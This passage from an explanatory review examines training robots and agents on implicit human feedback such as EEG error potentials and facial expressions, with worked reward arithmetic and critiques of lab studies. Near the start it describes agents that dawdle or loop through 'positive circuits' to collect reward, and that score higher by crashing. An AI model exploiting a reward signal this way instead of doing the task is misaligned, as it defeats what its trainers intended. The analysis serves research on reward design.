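When γ is 0.99, the bonus must exceed 29.7 under 0.5 − p and 79.2 under 1 − p. A feedback weight of 0.3 would reduce these thresholds to 8.9 and 23.8.

Viewers may become annoyed with a robot that dawdles. If the reward is 0.5 − p, where p is the decoder's estimated probability of an error, dawdling stops earning positive reward once p reaches 0.5, but if the reward is 1 − p, dawdling earns positive reward until the decoder is certain of an error. Both formulas depend on the decoder detecting the annoyance, which may be difficult when nothing in particular has happened.

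Penalties can create the opposite incentive. If each flag subtracts one point and f is 0.25, the agent loses 2.5 points on average by taking ten more right steps, but only 0.75 by having an accident that ends the run. It therefore scores higher by crashing.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that agents trained with explicit feedback can also linger to collect reward. People pressed keys to train an agent to reach a goal in a small grid world. Trainers tend to give more reward than punishment, and 86.6% of them created "positive circuits", loops of moves with a positive total reward. Agents that gave future rewards almost full weight could then collect more by repeating the loop than by reaching the goal. The same applies to rewards decoded from people's reactions, whether the positive offset comes from the person or from the formula.

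There are several ways to reduce the problem, each with limits:

- **Ignoring future rewards.** With γ at 0, the agent picks the action with the best immediate reaction and has no reason to prolong a run. Knox and Stone point out that people then have to guide every step, because the agent cannot work towards a distant goal.
- **Making all runs equally long.** A constant c adds c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to the return from a run of T steps, so it cannot change the order of policies if T is always the same. Knox and Stone got a similar effect by sending the agent back to the start after each success and letting rewards continue. This allowed agents with γ at 0.99 to learn well, but the positive bias still caused trouble for agents that mostly updated their estimates for nearby states.
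- **Correcting the average.** Wang's corrected reward gives right steps an average of 0, if s and f are known and constant. The agent then needs a success bonus or a small cost per step to give it a reason to finish.
- **Rewarding differences in value.** Xu's team first estimate how good each move is from the decoded signals. The reward is the value of the chosen move minus γ times the value of the best next move. Along a series of best moves, the discounted rewards cancel in pairs, leaving only the value of the starting position, provided the end of the run has a value of 0. Lingering then earns nothing extra, but errors in the estimated values still mislead the agent.
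- **Fading the human signal.** Xu's team also multiply this reward by 3e^(−e/80), where e is the number of completed runs. The weight falls from 3 to 1.1 after 80 runs and 0.15 after 240. This works if the task's own reward is correct. If people's reactions were meant to fix a faulty task reward, the fix fades as well.

### Delayed reactions

A frown can arrive after the agent has moved on to its next action. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, the method behind the museum's Mario agents, which spreads each piece of feedback over recent actions. If g(x) is the probability density of a delay of x seconds, an action that began t₁ seconds before the feedback and ended t₀ seconds before it receives this share of the credit:

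credit = ∫ g(x) dx, from t₀ to t₁

The shares add up to 1. Knox and Stone set g to zero for delays below 0.2 seconds, since people cannot respond faster. For a simulated car that acted about every 0.15 seconds, they treated all delays from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds as equally likely.

Suppose a robot acts every 1.5 seconds and a viewer's frown comes between 0.2 and 2.7 seconds after its cause, with all delays in that range equally likely. The probability density of the delay is then 1/2.5 = 0.4 per second. The decoder detects a frown half a second into the current action.

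| Action | When it took place | Delays that fit | Share of the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | From 0.5 seconds ago until now | 0.2–0.5 s | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |
| Previous | 2.0 to 0.5 seconds ago | 0.5–2.0 s | 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.60 |
| The one before | 3.5 to 2.0 seconds ago | 2.0–2.7 s | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |

A frown counted as −1 therefore lowers the three actions' scores by 0.12, 0.60 and 0.28. If the viewer reacted slowly and the oldest action was the mistake, 72% of the penalty goes to the other two actions.

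Such mistakes average out if the agent varies the order of its actions. Suppose each action receives 60% of its own reaction and 40% of its neighbours', with s at 0.75 and f at 0.25. In random order, the neighbours contribute the same amount to every action on average, and the gap between right and wrong actions shrinks from 0.50 to 0.30. If right and wrong actions always alternate, the wrong one scores 0.6 × (−0.75) + 0.4 × (−0.25) = −0.55 and the right one −0.45, a gap of only 0.10. With the same alternation, if the designer misjudges the delay so that only 40% of a reaction reaches its cause, the two scores swap and the error becomes systematic, so the agent learns the wrong action.

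The delay distribution has to match the signal. Li and colleagues explain that TAMER's distribution was inspired by response times in visual search tasks. In the Robotaxi study, however, frowns typically came about 1.5 seconds after the event. The delay can also depend on the judgement. When Xu's team asked people to label moves by pressing keys, responses took 364 milliseconds on average for right moves and 539 for wrong ones. A single distribution fitted mostly to approval would therefore assign blame to moves made after the wrong one. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) applies TAMER's method to spoken feedback, where the time needed to speak adds to the delay.

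The absence of a reaction is also hard to interpret. TAMER does not learn from moments without feedback, because the trainer may not be paying attention. A system that rewards every step without a detected error treats no reaction as approval. When the reaction to a mistake comes late, it first rewards the mistake and then punishes the action that follows.

Delay is less of a problem for EEG when events have a clear starting point. The decoder in Xu's experiment used the EEG from the 800 milliseconds after each move, and that window ended well before the next move.

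### Differences between people

One person may react more strongly than another to the same mistake, and a decoder may read one person's ordinary state as a sign of error. In the following example, two viewers differ in both respects, but the decoder ranks right and wrong actions correctly for both.

| | Viewer A | Viewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Error probability p after a right action | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Error probability p after a wrong action | 0.4 | 0.9 |
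| Reward 0.5 − p for a right action | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Reward 0.5 − p for a wrong action | +0.1 | −0.4 |

With a shared alarm threshold of 0.5, s and f would both be 0 for A and both be 1 for B, so the agent would learn nothing. Using 0.5 − p directly as the reward keeps good work ranked above mistakes for each viewer, but mistakes in front of A get a higher reward than good work in front of B. If the robot does different jobs for the two people, or can choose whom to serve, it may learn to prefer the jobs it does badly for A.

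The usual remedy is to normalise each person's scores by subtracting each score p from that person's average and dividing the result by their standard deviation. If each viewer sees as many right actions as wrong ones, both viewers' normalised scores are +1 for a right action and −1 for a wrong one. This removes differences in scale and threshold, so one agent can learn from both people.

Normalising also removes information about how well the robot serves each person. Everyone's average reward becomes 0, even if the robot fails someone nine times out of ten. If A were that person, A's average p would be 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.06, so each mistake would earn only −0.33. A designer can avoid this by fitting the average and spread in a calibration session with a fixed share of errors. Putting everyone on the same scale also hides how much people care. If B reacts more strongly because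 the mistakes do B more harm, the normalised reward understates that harm.

Dividing by a small spread also enlarges the noise of people whose signals carry little information. It is better to weight each person in proportion to s − f divided by the variance of their flags. If one viewer's decoder has rates of 0.75 and 0.25 and another's has 0.60 and 0.40, the first viewer's flags should count about 3.2 times as much when both watch the same event. This assumes that the two decoders err independently. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language models used as judges were worth only about two independent votes, and several viewers read by the same faulty decoder could also be worth fewer independent votes than their number. Weighting by reliability also gives less influence to people who are hard to read, who may include some of the disabled users that implicit feedback is supposed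 to help.

A person's scale can also change during training, as when praise fades once good behaviour becomes routine. According to *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), TAMER does not allow for this because it treats feedback as independent of the agent's current policy. Knox and Stone recommended models that can follow a changing target. Updating each viewer's average during training would compensate for fading praise, but it would also hide a real decline in the robot's performance if the decline were slow enough.

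## Live experiments in which a person's signals trained the agent

Nearly all live training experiments use EEG, but a few use facial expressions. Cui's team had ten live viewers train a Robotaxi agent with their facial expressions, and Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton trained a user interface the same way in *Face valuing* (2016). *Face valuing* had only one user, so its results don't establish how often the method would work for other people.

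### A robot that learned what gestures mean

In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (2017), Kim, Kirchner and colleagues used ErrPs to teach a robot arm the meaning of three hand gestures. A sensor with two infrared cameras reduced each gesture to four numbers, three for the direction of the palm and one for how far the hand was closed. The arm could move left, right or forward. It had to learn to tell the gestures apart while also learning which move each one called for. Its only reward during the live session came from the person's EEG. The reward was 1 if the decoder found no ErrP after the move and 0 if it found one.

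In this kind of task, called a contextual bandit, the agent receives some information (the context), picks one action, gets a reward and starts again. The arm returned to its starting position after each move, so no move affected the next one. The agent had no route to plan and could not earn more reward by prolonging a run. Moves were at least a second apart, so there was little doubt about which one had caused a reaction. The agent only had to find the best of three actions for each gesture, which makes this one of the easiest tasks to learn from ErrPs.

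The robot used a modified form of LinUCB, an algorithm that estimates each action's reward as a weighted sum of the context numbers and adds a bonus for uncertainty. It then takes the action with the highest total. For a single gesture with a constant context, the standard version reduces to

score = R/(n + 1) + 2/√(n + 1)

where n is the number of times the robot has tried the action and R is the total reward from those attempts. The 2 is the researchers' setting for the size of the bonus. An untried action scores 2, which is more than any tried action can score, so the robot tries all three moves once. Suppose one move then earns 1 every time. After eight attempts it scores 0.89 + 0.67 = 1.56, while a move that earned nothing on its only attempt scores 1.41. The robot would make the successful move 18 times in all before giving the other one a second chance.

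The researchers worried more about missing an error, which would reward a wrong move, than about a false alarm, which would only withhold a reward. They therefore checked two overlapping stretches of EEG after each move and gave the reward only if neither contained an ErrP. To calibrate the decoder, each person first watched 360 preprogrammed moves, 40 of them wrong. This took 24 minutes with the simulated arm and 48 minutes with the real one.

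| | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 7 | 7, two of whom had also used the simulation |
| Who chose the gesture | On-screen instructions | The participant |
| Moves per person | 90 | 60 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 87% |
| False-alarm rate | 14% | 7% |
| Balanced accuracy (range) | 91% (84–99%) | 90% (73–98%) |
| Wrong moves per person (range) | 9.6 (5–19) | 4.9 (4–7) |

A robot that picked at random would have made about 60 wrong moves out of 90 in the simulation. The number of wrong moves fell significantly from the first half of the session to the second (p < 0.016). With seven people, the test can give a p-value that low only if the robot improved for all of them. False alarms did little harm. One person's decoder wrongly flagged 27% of correct moves, but the robot still made only six wrong moves.

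The sensitivity for the real arm is less certain than it looks, because the robot made only 34 wrong moves across all seven people, of which the decoders caught 28. Sensitivity was 50% and 57% for the two people with whom the robot made the most mistakes, but these percentages are based on only six and seven errors.

The researchers also gave the robot a head start. Before each live session, they showed it three examples of each gesture from another person, with perfect feedback, so that it would not begin with constant mistakes. They did not test a robot that had this head start followed by random rewards, so some of the success may have come from the examples. Errors fell during the session, which suggests that the ErrPs also helped. One participant trained a robot without the head start, and the learning was still stable.

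The paper does not describe what participants knew about how the robot used their EEG. However, they were giving the robot commands, which tends to produce stronger ErrPs than watching does. A follow-up, *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning*, added a fourth gesture for moving upward. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviews the follow-up and reports that the decoders were right about 87% of the time. The robot's learning depended heavily on how well the decoder worked for each person, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

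### A cursor that people did not know they were steering

*Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity* (Zander, Krol and colleagues, 2016) describes the clearest test of feedback that people do not intend. Participants watched a red cursor on a grid with a target in one corner. Every three seconds, the cursor jumped to a neighbouring point in one of up to eight directions. The participants did not know that they had any influence on it.

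Nineteen people first watched 600 random cursor jumps each. The researchers used each person's EEG from 50 to 450 milliseconds after each jump to train a decoder to distinguish jumps straight towards the target from jumps at least 135 degrees off. Sixteen of the participants then took part in the live test, with 120 jumps on a four-by-four grid and 120 on a six-by-six grid. If the decoder classified a jump as correct, the program made the cursor more likely to go in that direction again. The table shows the median number of jumps the cursor took to reach the target.

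| How the cursor moved | 4 × 4 grid | 6 × 6 grid |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 27 | 90 |
| Guided by the person's brain responses | 13 | 23 |
| Guided by perfect feedback (simulated) | 10 | 14 |

Brain responses closed 82% of the gap between random movement and perfect feedback on the small grid and 88% on the large one, although the decoder had no training data from the large grid. Some runs were slower than the medians suggest. On the large grid, the 16 participants watched 1,920 jumps in total, and the cursor reached the target 47 times, or about once every 41 jumps. The program only had to learn a preference among eight directions, so the task is closer to a bandit problem than to a long sequence of decisions.

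After every cursor jump, participants had to press one key if the move was acceptable for reaching the target and another if it was not. The program ignored the keys, and nobody was trying to steer the cursor, so the brain responses count as implicit feedback. But pressing a key made people evaluate every jump, and someone who only occasionally glances at a household robot might respond more weakly.

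Finger movements picked up by the decoder are unlikely to explain the result, because participants pressed both keys with the same finger and the signal came mainly from the medial prefrontal cortex, in the middle of the frontal lobes.

The brain responses also contained more information than the program used. Although the researchers had trained the decoder only on very good and very bad jumps, its output changed steadily with the direction of the jumps in between. An agent could use this to learn how wrong an action was. The brain wave differed more between good and slightly wrong jumps than between bad and very bad ones. It did not differ significantly among the three worst groups of directions, much as the Robotaxi viewers reacted similarly to small and large penalties.

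Zander's team warn that a system of this kind could choose its actions to draw particular information out of a person, and that using unconscious responses threatens informed consent. They recommend that users always be fully informed about what the system is doing and why. Users of a product that followed this advice would know about the decoder, unlike the participants in the experiment.

### Learning routes with several steps

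People who control an artificial arm through a brain-machine interface usually have to learn to produce a suitable brain signal for each movement. Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, tested an alternative in which the device tries out movements and learns from the person's ErrPs. Twelve able-bodied volunteers did three tasks on separate days. Only the volunteers knew where the target was, and the researchers asked them to assess whether each movement was correct.

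The device learned with Q-learning. After moving from position s to position s′ with action a, it updated its estimate for that action as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.1 × [r + 0.4 × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The reward r was −1 if the decoder found an error-related potential (ErrP) and +1 if it did not. The maximum is the device's highest estimate for any action a′ at the new position. If all estimates start at 0, the first update lowers the estimate for a flagged move to −0.1 or raises the estimate for an unflagged one to +0.1. The discount factor is 0.4, so a reward three moves away counts for only 0.4³, or about 0.06, of its full value. The estimates therefore depend mostly on the person's response to the move itself, and the person has to watch the device in nearly every position. The low discount factor also means that the device gains little from taking a detour to collect more +1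 rewards.

| | Cursor on a line | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 9 | 13 | 13 |
| Possible moves | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Decoder accuracy | 73.8% | 72.5% | 74.3% |
| Targets reached in 100 moves | 12.4 | 12.5 | 12.8 |
| Targets reached with random moves | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Moves needed after learning, where 1 is the shortest route | 1.19 | 2.00 | 1.97 |

The device began each run with no knowledge of the target and made 100 moves in about four or five minutes. Calibration took 25 minutes on average, far longer than teaching the device a single target, but the volunteers could then reuse the decoder for targets that had not appeared in calibration. On these new targets, the simulated arm reached the target 14.4 times per run and the real arm 12.5 times.

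Iturrate's team compared the device with one that moved randomly, and also calculated how many correct moves it would learn from random rewards of +1 and −1. The second comparison is a stronger control because it rules out the possibility that the learning rule finds good routes by itself. With real ErrPs, the device did significantly better than with random rewards within about 15 moves. The team also checked whether the decoder was detecting eye movements, and found that it could not tell the directions of movement apart when the person's judgement was the same.

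*Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* describes an experiment by Roset and colleagues with uninjured people and people with spinal cord injuries. A program learned to recognise from participants' brain activity whether they wanted to open or close a hand, using their error-related potentials (ErrPs) as feedback. It kept what it had learned from one session to the next, and over four sessions on different days its accuracy rose from chance and approached that of the ErrP decoder, which was 68.8% for uninjured participants and 64.2% for those with spinal cord injuries.

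Small tasks may not need an accurate decoder. Achanccaray and colleagues describe an experiment by Schiatti and colleagues (2018) in which a robot arm learned to reach a target along a line after about nine rounds, although the decoders were right only about 60% of the time.

Akinola and colleagues tried a larger task in *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals*. Seven people watched a wheeled robot in a simulated 11 by 12 metre room. Every 1.5 seconds, the robot drove 30 centimetres forward or turned by 30 degrees. It had to reach a goal 17 to 19 moves away without hitting obstacles. The task's own reward was 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for a collision and −1 for any other move. A robot that learned from this reward alone almost never reached the goal and failed to learn the task.

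After 20 minutes of calibration and a five-minute test of the decoder, each participant watched the robot for 25 minutes, or about 1,000 moves. Meanwhile, a small neural network learned to predict which moves would not cause an ErrP, and the robot followed its predictions. For the rest of training, the robot practised without the person and learned from the task's reward. The network controlled the robot in 80% of practice runs at first, falling steadily to zero by the middle of training.

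The method worked for the five people whose decoders were right 60% to 67% of the time and failed for the two whose decoders were right 56% and 57% of the time. As a rough control, these two failures suggest that the robot needed real information from the person and not just a second policy to follow. Akinola and colleagues suggest that these two people may not have been engaged enough by the task or may produce weaker brain signals.

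In this design, the human signal affects only which moves the robot tries early on, so a poor decoder can waste practice time but cannot change what counts as success. For the same reason, the robot cannot learn a personal preference that the task's reward leaves out. The robots of Kim and Kirchner's team and of Iturrate's team could learn such preferences, because the human signal was their only reward during live training.

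### Correcting a robot without teaching it

A robot can also use an ErrP to correct a mistake as it happens, without learning from it. *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a robot called Baxter, which had to reach for one of two objects. A light showed the person which object was correct. Baxter moved its arm sideways towards one of them, and the decoder analysed the next 800 milliseconds of EEG. If the decoder found an ErrP, Baxter switched to the other object.

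Seven people watched Baxter knowing that their EEG had no effect on it, and five took part in the live version. The researchers excluded one of these five, who had been meditating during the task. Each live session had four blocks of 50 attempts, and the first block was for calibration.

In the live version, Baxter's first choice was correct 70% of the time. When the researchers later analysed the live recordings using all the data from each session, the decoder was right 64% of the time. It had done worse during the sessions themselves. With only two objects, Baxter's final choice is correct whenever the decoder is correct. A 64% accurate decoder would therefore reduce Baxter's success from 70% to 64%, so ignoring the person would have worked better. The researchers had set the decoder to favour catching errors over avoiding false alarms, because a missed error could break something or injure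 someone.

Correcting a robot's individual mistakes takes a more accurate decoder than training it does, because a learning agent can average many readings. If a decoder flags 64% of wrong moves and 36% of right ones, about 53 reactions to each action would separate right from wrong by three standard errors. After that training, a robot that sorted cans and bottles could work correctly with nobody watching. Baxter could not have learned to do this, because the correct object was random on each attempt.

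For tasks with more than two options, DelPreto and colleagues (2020) added hand gestures to show the robot which one was right. As Achanccaray and colleagues describe it, a robot chose a place to drill, an ErrP triggered a correction, and the supervisor then gestured left or right while sensors recorded their muscle activity. The robot ended up at the correct target 97.3% of the time. But ErrP detection was only about 54% accurate in a test with two people, so the gestures, which are explicit feedback, were probably the main reason the robot reached the right target.

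The most useful result from the Baxter experiment is a second ErrP that appeared only in the live version. People produced it when Baxter wrongly switched objects or failed to switch when it should have, and it was about twice as large as the first. In later analysis, a decoder detected it with 87% accuracy after a wrong switch and 83% after a failure to switch. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues think it was stronger because people knew the robot was supposed to respond to them. Zander's participants could not have had this reaction, since they did not know the cursor was responding to them.

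However, Baxter's screen changed from a neutral face to an embarrassed one whenever the decoder signaled an error. People may have been reacting partly to the face, or to the arm suddenly changing direction, rather than only to the wrong switch.

### Few live studies in recent years

Achanccaray and colleagues searched four databases in October 2025 for experiments that used ErrPs in human-robot collaboration. They found 13 articles, all on laboratory work. Among these, the most recent in which a robot learned from a person's live signals date from 2020. A 2025 experiment by Omer and colleagues used live EEG, but to help a mobile robot correct its path around obstacles. The search missed Akinola's study, so it may have missed others, but live training seems to be rare.

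Much recent work trains agents on recordings instead, as Kim and colleagues did with their simulated arm. In *Machine learning-based strategies for detection and application of neurobiological error-related reinforcement signals*, Xavier Fidêncio tested bandit agents that learn what a person intends from brain activity, with ErrPs as the reward. The agents were correct about 72% of the time on a public dataset and 63% of the time on a new one. The same thesis presents an ErrP decoder built from simulated people, which reached balanced accuracies of 63% to 73% on four datasets without calibration. If that held up in live use, people could spend their time teaching the agent instead of calibrating the decoder.

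### Fatigue, boredom and changing reactions

A person's brain responses could change while an agent learns. Mistakes become rarer, which tends to make the response to each one larger. The person may also get tired or bored, or respond less to something that keeps happening, which is called habituation. Only live experiments can show how these effects combine.

In Iturrate's experiment, the decoder's accuracy stayed about the same throughout each run, even though the device went from moving randomly to taking nearly the shortest route. But the decoder could have become worse at detecting wrong moves late in a run without much effect on overall accuracy, because wrong moves were rare by then. If 15% of moves were wrong and the share the decoder detected fell from 74% to 54%, accuracy would fall by only three percentage points. The device also kept making a random move 20% of the time, so the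 volunteers could not get used to one that made no mistakes.

The brain response can persist through many repetitions. Zander's participants had watched 720 cursor jumps, which takes 36 minutes not counting breaks, before they reached the larger grid, and their responses still guided the cursor well. Having to press a key after each jump probably helped them stay attentive.

Without such a task, attention may fade. Achanccaray and colleagues describe a study by Fuji and Natsume (2024) in which people advised a simulated robot on which way to go as it explored a large maze, and the robot sometimes went a different way. Some participants became bored in the second half, and their ErrPs became smaller. In another study in the review, by John and colleagues (2024), people moved a robot arm while doing mental arithmetic. Harder arithmetic led to smaller ErrPs when the arm stopped unexpectedly.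 Neither robot was learning, but the results suggest that a household robot would get weaker signals from an owner who was cooking or thinking about work.

Watching closely also takes effort. Nine other people rated the workload of Iturrate's three tasks on a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Their ratings averaged 28 for the cursor, 42 for the simulated arm and 47 for the real arm.

People can also learn during the experiment, which makes it harder to tell what the agent has learned. In a game that Ehrlich and Cheng designed, a humanoid robot secretly chose one of three objects, and the person had to guess which one from how the robot moved its gaze. The robot used the person's ErrPs to adapt its gaze. According to Achanccaray and colleagues, correct guesses rose from 33% to between 70% and 90% within 10 to 40 rounds. Some of this improvement may have come from people learning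 to read the robot. That helps if the two will keep working together, but a new partner might have to start from the beginning.

Researchers could separate these effects by pausing the agent's learning for a few minutes late in a session and having it make mistakes as often as it did at the start. Weaker responses than at the start would point to fatigue or habituation, since the error rate would be the same. Researchers could also show the trained agent to someone who had not spent an hour watching it improve.

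## Training experiments with recorded or simulated reactions

Reinforcement learning usually takes more steps than a person could watch. In July 2025, Kim and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm for 150,000 steps per run and based part of its reward on two-second pieces of EEG. A viewer would need 83 hours to supply a new piece for every step of one run, and the study included five runs for each of twelve people. Researchers repeat runs because the same program can succeed or fail depending on the random numbers it starts with. Poole and Lee write that EEG equipment is also slow to set up and needs frequent attention during a long session.

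Most reported training gains therefore come from agents that learned from stored recordings, or from a formula that takes the place of a viewer.

### A formula in place of a viewer

*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) used a program to simulate a viewer. The agent had to find the goal in an eight-by-eight maze, starting five squares away. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.01 for every step. The simulated viewer sent +1 after a move that brought the agent closer to the goal, measured in rows plus columns, and −1 after any other move.

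The researchers then made this viewer less helpful. Its signals arrived immediately 30% of the time, one move late 60% of the time, and two moves late 10% of the time. It also sometimes gave no signal, and in some tests it stopped responding permanently after 30 games.

An agent that ignores the delay credits 70% of these signals to the wrong move. Adding the signals to the task's reward helped when they arrived on time, but when they were delayed it was no better than the task's reward alone. Other agents spread each signal over the last three moves. They wrongly treated the three possible delays as equally likely, but the move that caused the signal was always among the three.

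Arakawa's team got the best results from an agent that kept two separate estimates. Q(s, a) is the return it expects from the task after action a in state s, and H(s, a) is the feedback it expects from the viewer. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

α_q Q(s, a) + α_h H(s, a)

Both weights start at 1, and α_h shrinks by 0.01% at every step, so it halves after about 6,900 steps. The viewer influences which moves the agent tries early on, but not its measure of success. An agent that used only H did badly when feedback was rare and stopped improving once the viewer left. The agent with both estimates kept improving because it could still learn from the task. It also did best in a taxi game, where the right direction changes once the passenger is on board.

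The simulated viewer always had the goal's location, which makes the test easier than it would be with a person. Its feedback contained systematic errors but no random ones. It did not account for walls, so it punished the agent for stepping away from the goal to get around one. Gradually reducing the viewer's influence gives the agent a chance to correct this.

The reward contained random mistakes only in the team's experiment with a small robot car, which learned a real maze from a user's face. Their software counted a happy face as +1 and anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness as −1, and got the sign wrong about 15% of the time. The car learned to get through the maze, but the team published no results for a car without a viewer, so how much the face helped is unknown. Counting happy faces as approval would also have failed with the students in Hoque's study, because most of them smiled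 at a broken web form.

### Brain signals from three grid games

Xu and colleagues recorded EEG from five people watching a program play three simple games, then used the recordings to train a decoder to tell right moves from wrong ones. They also tested whether a decoder trained on one game worked on another.

| Game | What the agent does | AUC, trained on the same game | AUC, trained on another game |
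|---|---|---|---|
| Wobble | Moves a cursor left or right to a target up to three squares away | 0.77 | 0.68 (from Maze) |
| Catch | Moves a cart left or right, or waits, to catch a falling egg | 0.83 | 0.79 (from Maze) |
| Maze | Moves in four directions to a fixed goal on a 10 × 10 grid | 0.89 | 0.81 (from Catch), 0.69 (from Wobble) |

Transfer between games matters because training a decoder requires labelled examples. Researchers can label examples from Catch because the right move is obvious, but they may not yet know the right moves in a new task. A decoder trained on another game can help find them.

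The transfer from Catch to Maze looks more promising than Ehrlich and Cheng's results, in which accuracy fell sharply between a cursor and a robot. But Xu's games look much alike, with a small shape jumping from square to square every 1.5 seconds in each. Wobble was a poor source of training data despite this similarity, and the decoder still needed calibration data from each viewer.

#### Turning the labels into a reward

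Decoded labels contain many mistakes, so Xu's team designed a training method to tolerate them. It has five steps.

1. A search program plays the maze 10 or 20 times. At each position, it picks the move with the highest value of Q(s, a) + 0.5 √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)), where Q is the average result after that move and N counts visits. The second term favours moves it has rarely tried. The games therefore cover much of the maze without wandering too far from good solutions.
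2. A person watches these games before the agent starts training, and the decoder labels every move as right or wrong.
3. A neural network learns a score Q_h(s, a) for how good the person seems to find each move. The method converts the scores into probabilities, π_h(a | s) = exp(Q_h(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(Q_h(s, b)/α), where the sum covers all moves b. Training raises the probability of moves labelled right and lowers that of moves labelled wrong.
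4. The method adds a number t(s) to all the scores at a position. It chooses these numbers to keep the final rewards small, using the labelled games and some random moves that nobody has labelled. All moves at a position get the same addition, so their order doesn't change.
5. The agent trains on the task's reward plus a reward based on the adjusted scores, whose weight fades as training goes on.

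For example, if α is 1 and the four moves at a junction have scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0, the first move has a probability of 71% and the others just under 10% each. In the published objective, each label adds a number between 0 and 1 to the total, so a few wrong labels cannot dominate the total.

#### Faster training with fewer labels

Training ended when the agent had won 32 games in a row. Xu's team report that the human signal made training 2.25 times as fast, and that 20 labelled games helped more than 10. The agent without a human signal also solved the maze eventually. Poole and Lee point out that it is unclear how well the method would work without any reward from the task.

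The researchers also tried asking for a label after every move the agent made during training. This took 2,070 labels on average. The new method took 506, which is 75.56% fewer, and the agent learned faster with the smaller set.

A viewer could not have supplied the larger set during the experiment. At one move every 1.5 seconds, 2,070 moves take 52 minutes, but Xu's team report that each person spent less than 15 minutes on each game, which is enough for 600 moves at most. The average of 506 labels would fit in that time, though one person's 681 would take 17 minutes. The published learning curves also average ten runs, which would take more than eight hours per person with a label for every move.

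The team must therefore have reused recorded labels, at least for the larger set. Reusing labels simulates a person who never gets tired and whose expectations never change. Labels from a live viewer might get worse after 50 minutes of watching a maze.

The speed comparison also gives the new method an advantage, because the agent without a human signal received neither the unlabelled moves nor the good games that the search program had found using wins and losses. Training another agent on the same games with shuffled labels would show how much the viewer's judgement added. Xu's team did find that their method learned faster than a simpler one that used the same games and labels. Leaving out t(s) or the fading weight slowed it down, but these tests used data from only two people.

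The number of viewers is also uncertain. Xu's team report recruiting five people, but their table of decoding accuracy lists twelve. The decoder correctly classified 60% of wrong moves and 56% of right moves for the viewer who was hardest to read, and 80% and 85% for the easiest. By the formula for random noise, an agent would need about 28 times as many reactions from the hardest viewer to read as from the easiest.

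Requesting feedback only when the system is unsure about a move could save some of that time. Poole and Lee describe a system by Zizhao Wang and colleagues that does this and gives extra weight to feedback that fits a confident prediction. The team used simulated feedback to check that each part of the system helped, then tested it with real brain signals. The system improved learning even when decoders were right only 55% to 60% of the time. Relying on confident predictions reduces the effect of random errors, but if a decoder always misjudges the same move, the system could become confident in the mistake.

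#### Brain signals compared with buttons

Xu's team argue that brain signals give better labels than key presses, but their key presses came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, not from the people who wore the EEG caps. The workers watched an agent that made the right move 80% of the time, and pressed one key for right moves and another for wrong ones. The team excluded everyone who responded to fewer than half the moves, which was a quarter of the workers at the slowest speed and 43% at the fastest.

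| Time per move | Right moves labelled correctly | Wrong moves labelled correctly | Comfort rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 74% | 53% | 5.4 |
| 1.0 second | 70% | 53% | 4.9 |
| 0.5 seconds | 56% | 22% | 3.9 |

The comfort ratings include the workers whom the team later excluded.

At the slowest speed, workers marked as wrong at least 53% of wrong moves and at most 26% of right ones, a gap of at least 27 percentage points. The researchers describe 53% as only slightly better than random labelling, which is too harsh because workers could also press nothing. The table counts a missing press as a failure, although it only leaves the agent without information, while a wrong press misleads it.

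The gap for brain signals averaged 43 points, so they may well be better than key presses at this speed. But this compares strangers working online with volunteers in a supervised laboratory session. A fairer test would have had the EEG viewers press keys in a second session.

Poole and Lee describe an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which people watched two clips of a simulated agent and silently decided which they preferred. The computer then picked a clip at random, and an error-related potential (ErrP) was supposed to show when it had picked the other one. The decoders were right 67% of the time. For most participants, agents learned slightly less well from these signals than from explicit choices made with buttons, though Luo's team report that they could collect the brain signals faster. The signals were only partly implicit, because people first had to choose a clip deliberately.

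### Recordings of one robot as rewards for another

Suzie Kim's team at Korea University published two experiments in 2025 with a much harder task. A simulated arm with several joints had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal without hitting nearby obstacles. In the July version, the object was a red can, and the obstacles were a lemon, a cereal box, a green bottle and some bread.

The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded in July, as training went on.

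| Reward during training | First 50,000 steps | Next 50,000 | Last 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success and collisions only (sparse) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| The sparse reward plus recorded EEG | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| The sparse reward plus points for following an ideal path (dense) | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.54 |

Kim and colleagues describe the results with EEG as comparable to those with the dense reward. EEG improved greatly on the sparse reward, but its score of 0.39 is still well below the dense reward's 0.54. They also conclude that EEG made the arm follow paths that people prefer. However, they measured this by comparing the arm's path with one they had chosen in advance, and nobody whose EEG they used had ever seen the arm. Kim's (2025) master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, reports the same experiment with the same numbers,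 so it is not independent confirmation.

#### How a recording could match an action

The recordings came from Ehrlich and Cheng's experiment, in which people watched a Nao robot turn its head the right or wrong way. To reward the arm for a movement, Kim's program picked one of these recorded responses to a head turn, so what the experiment shows depends on how the program picked them.

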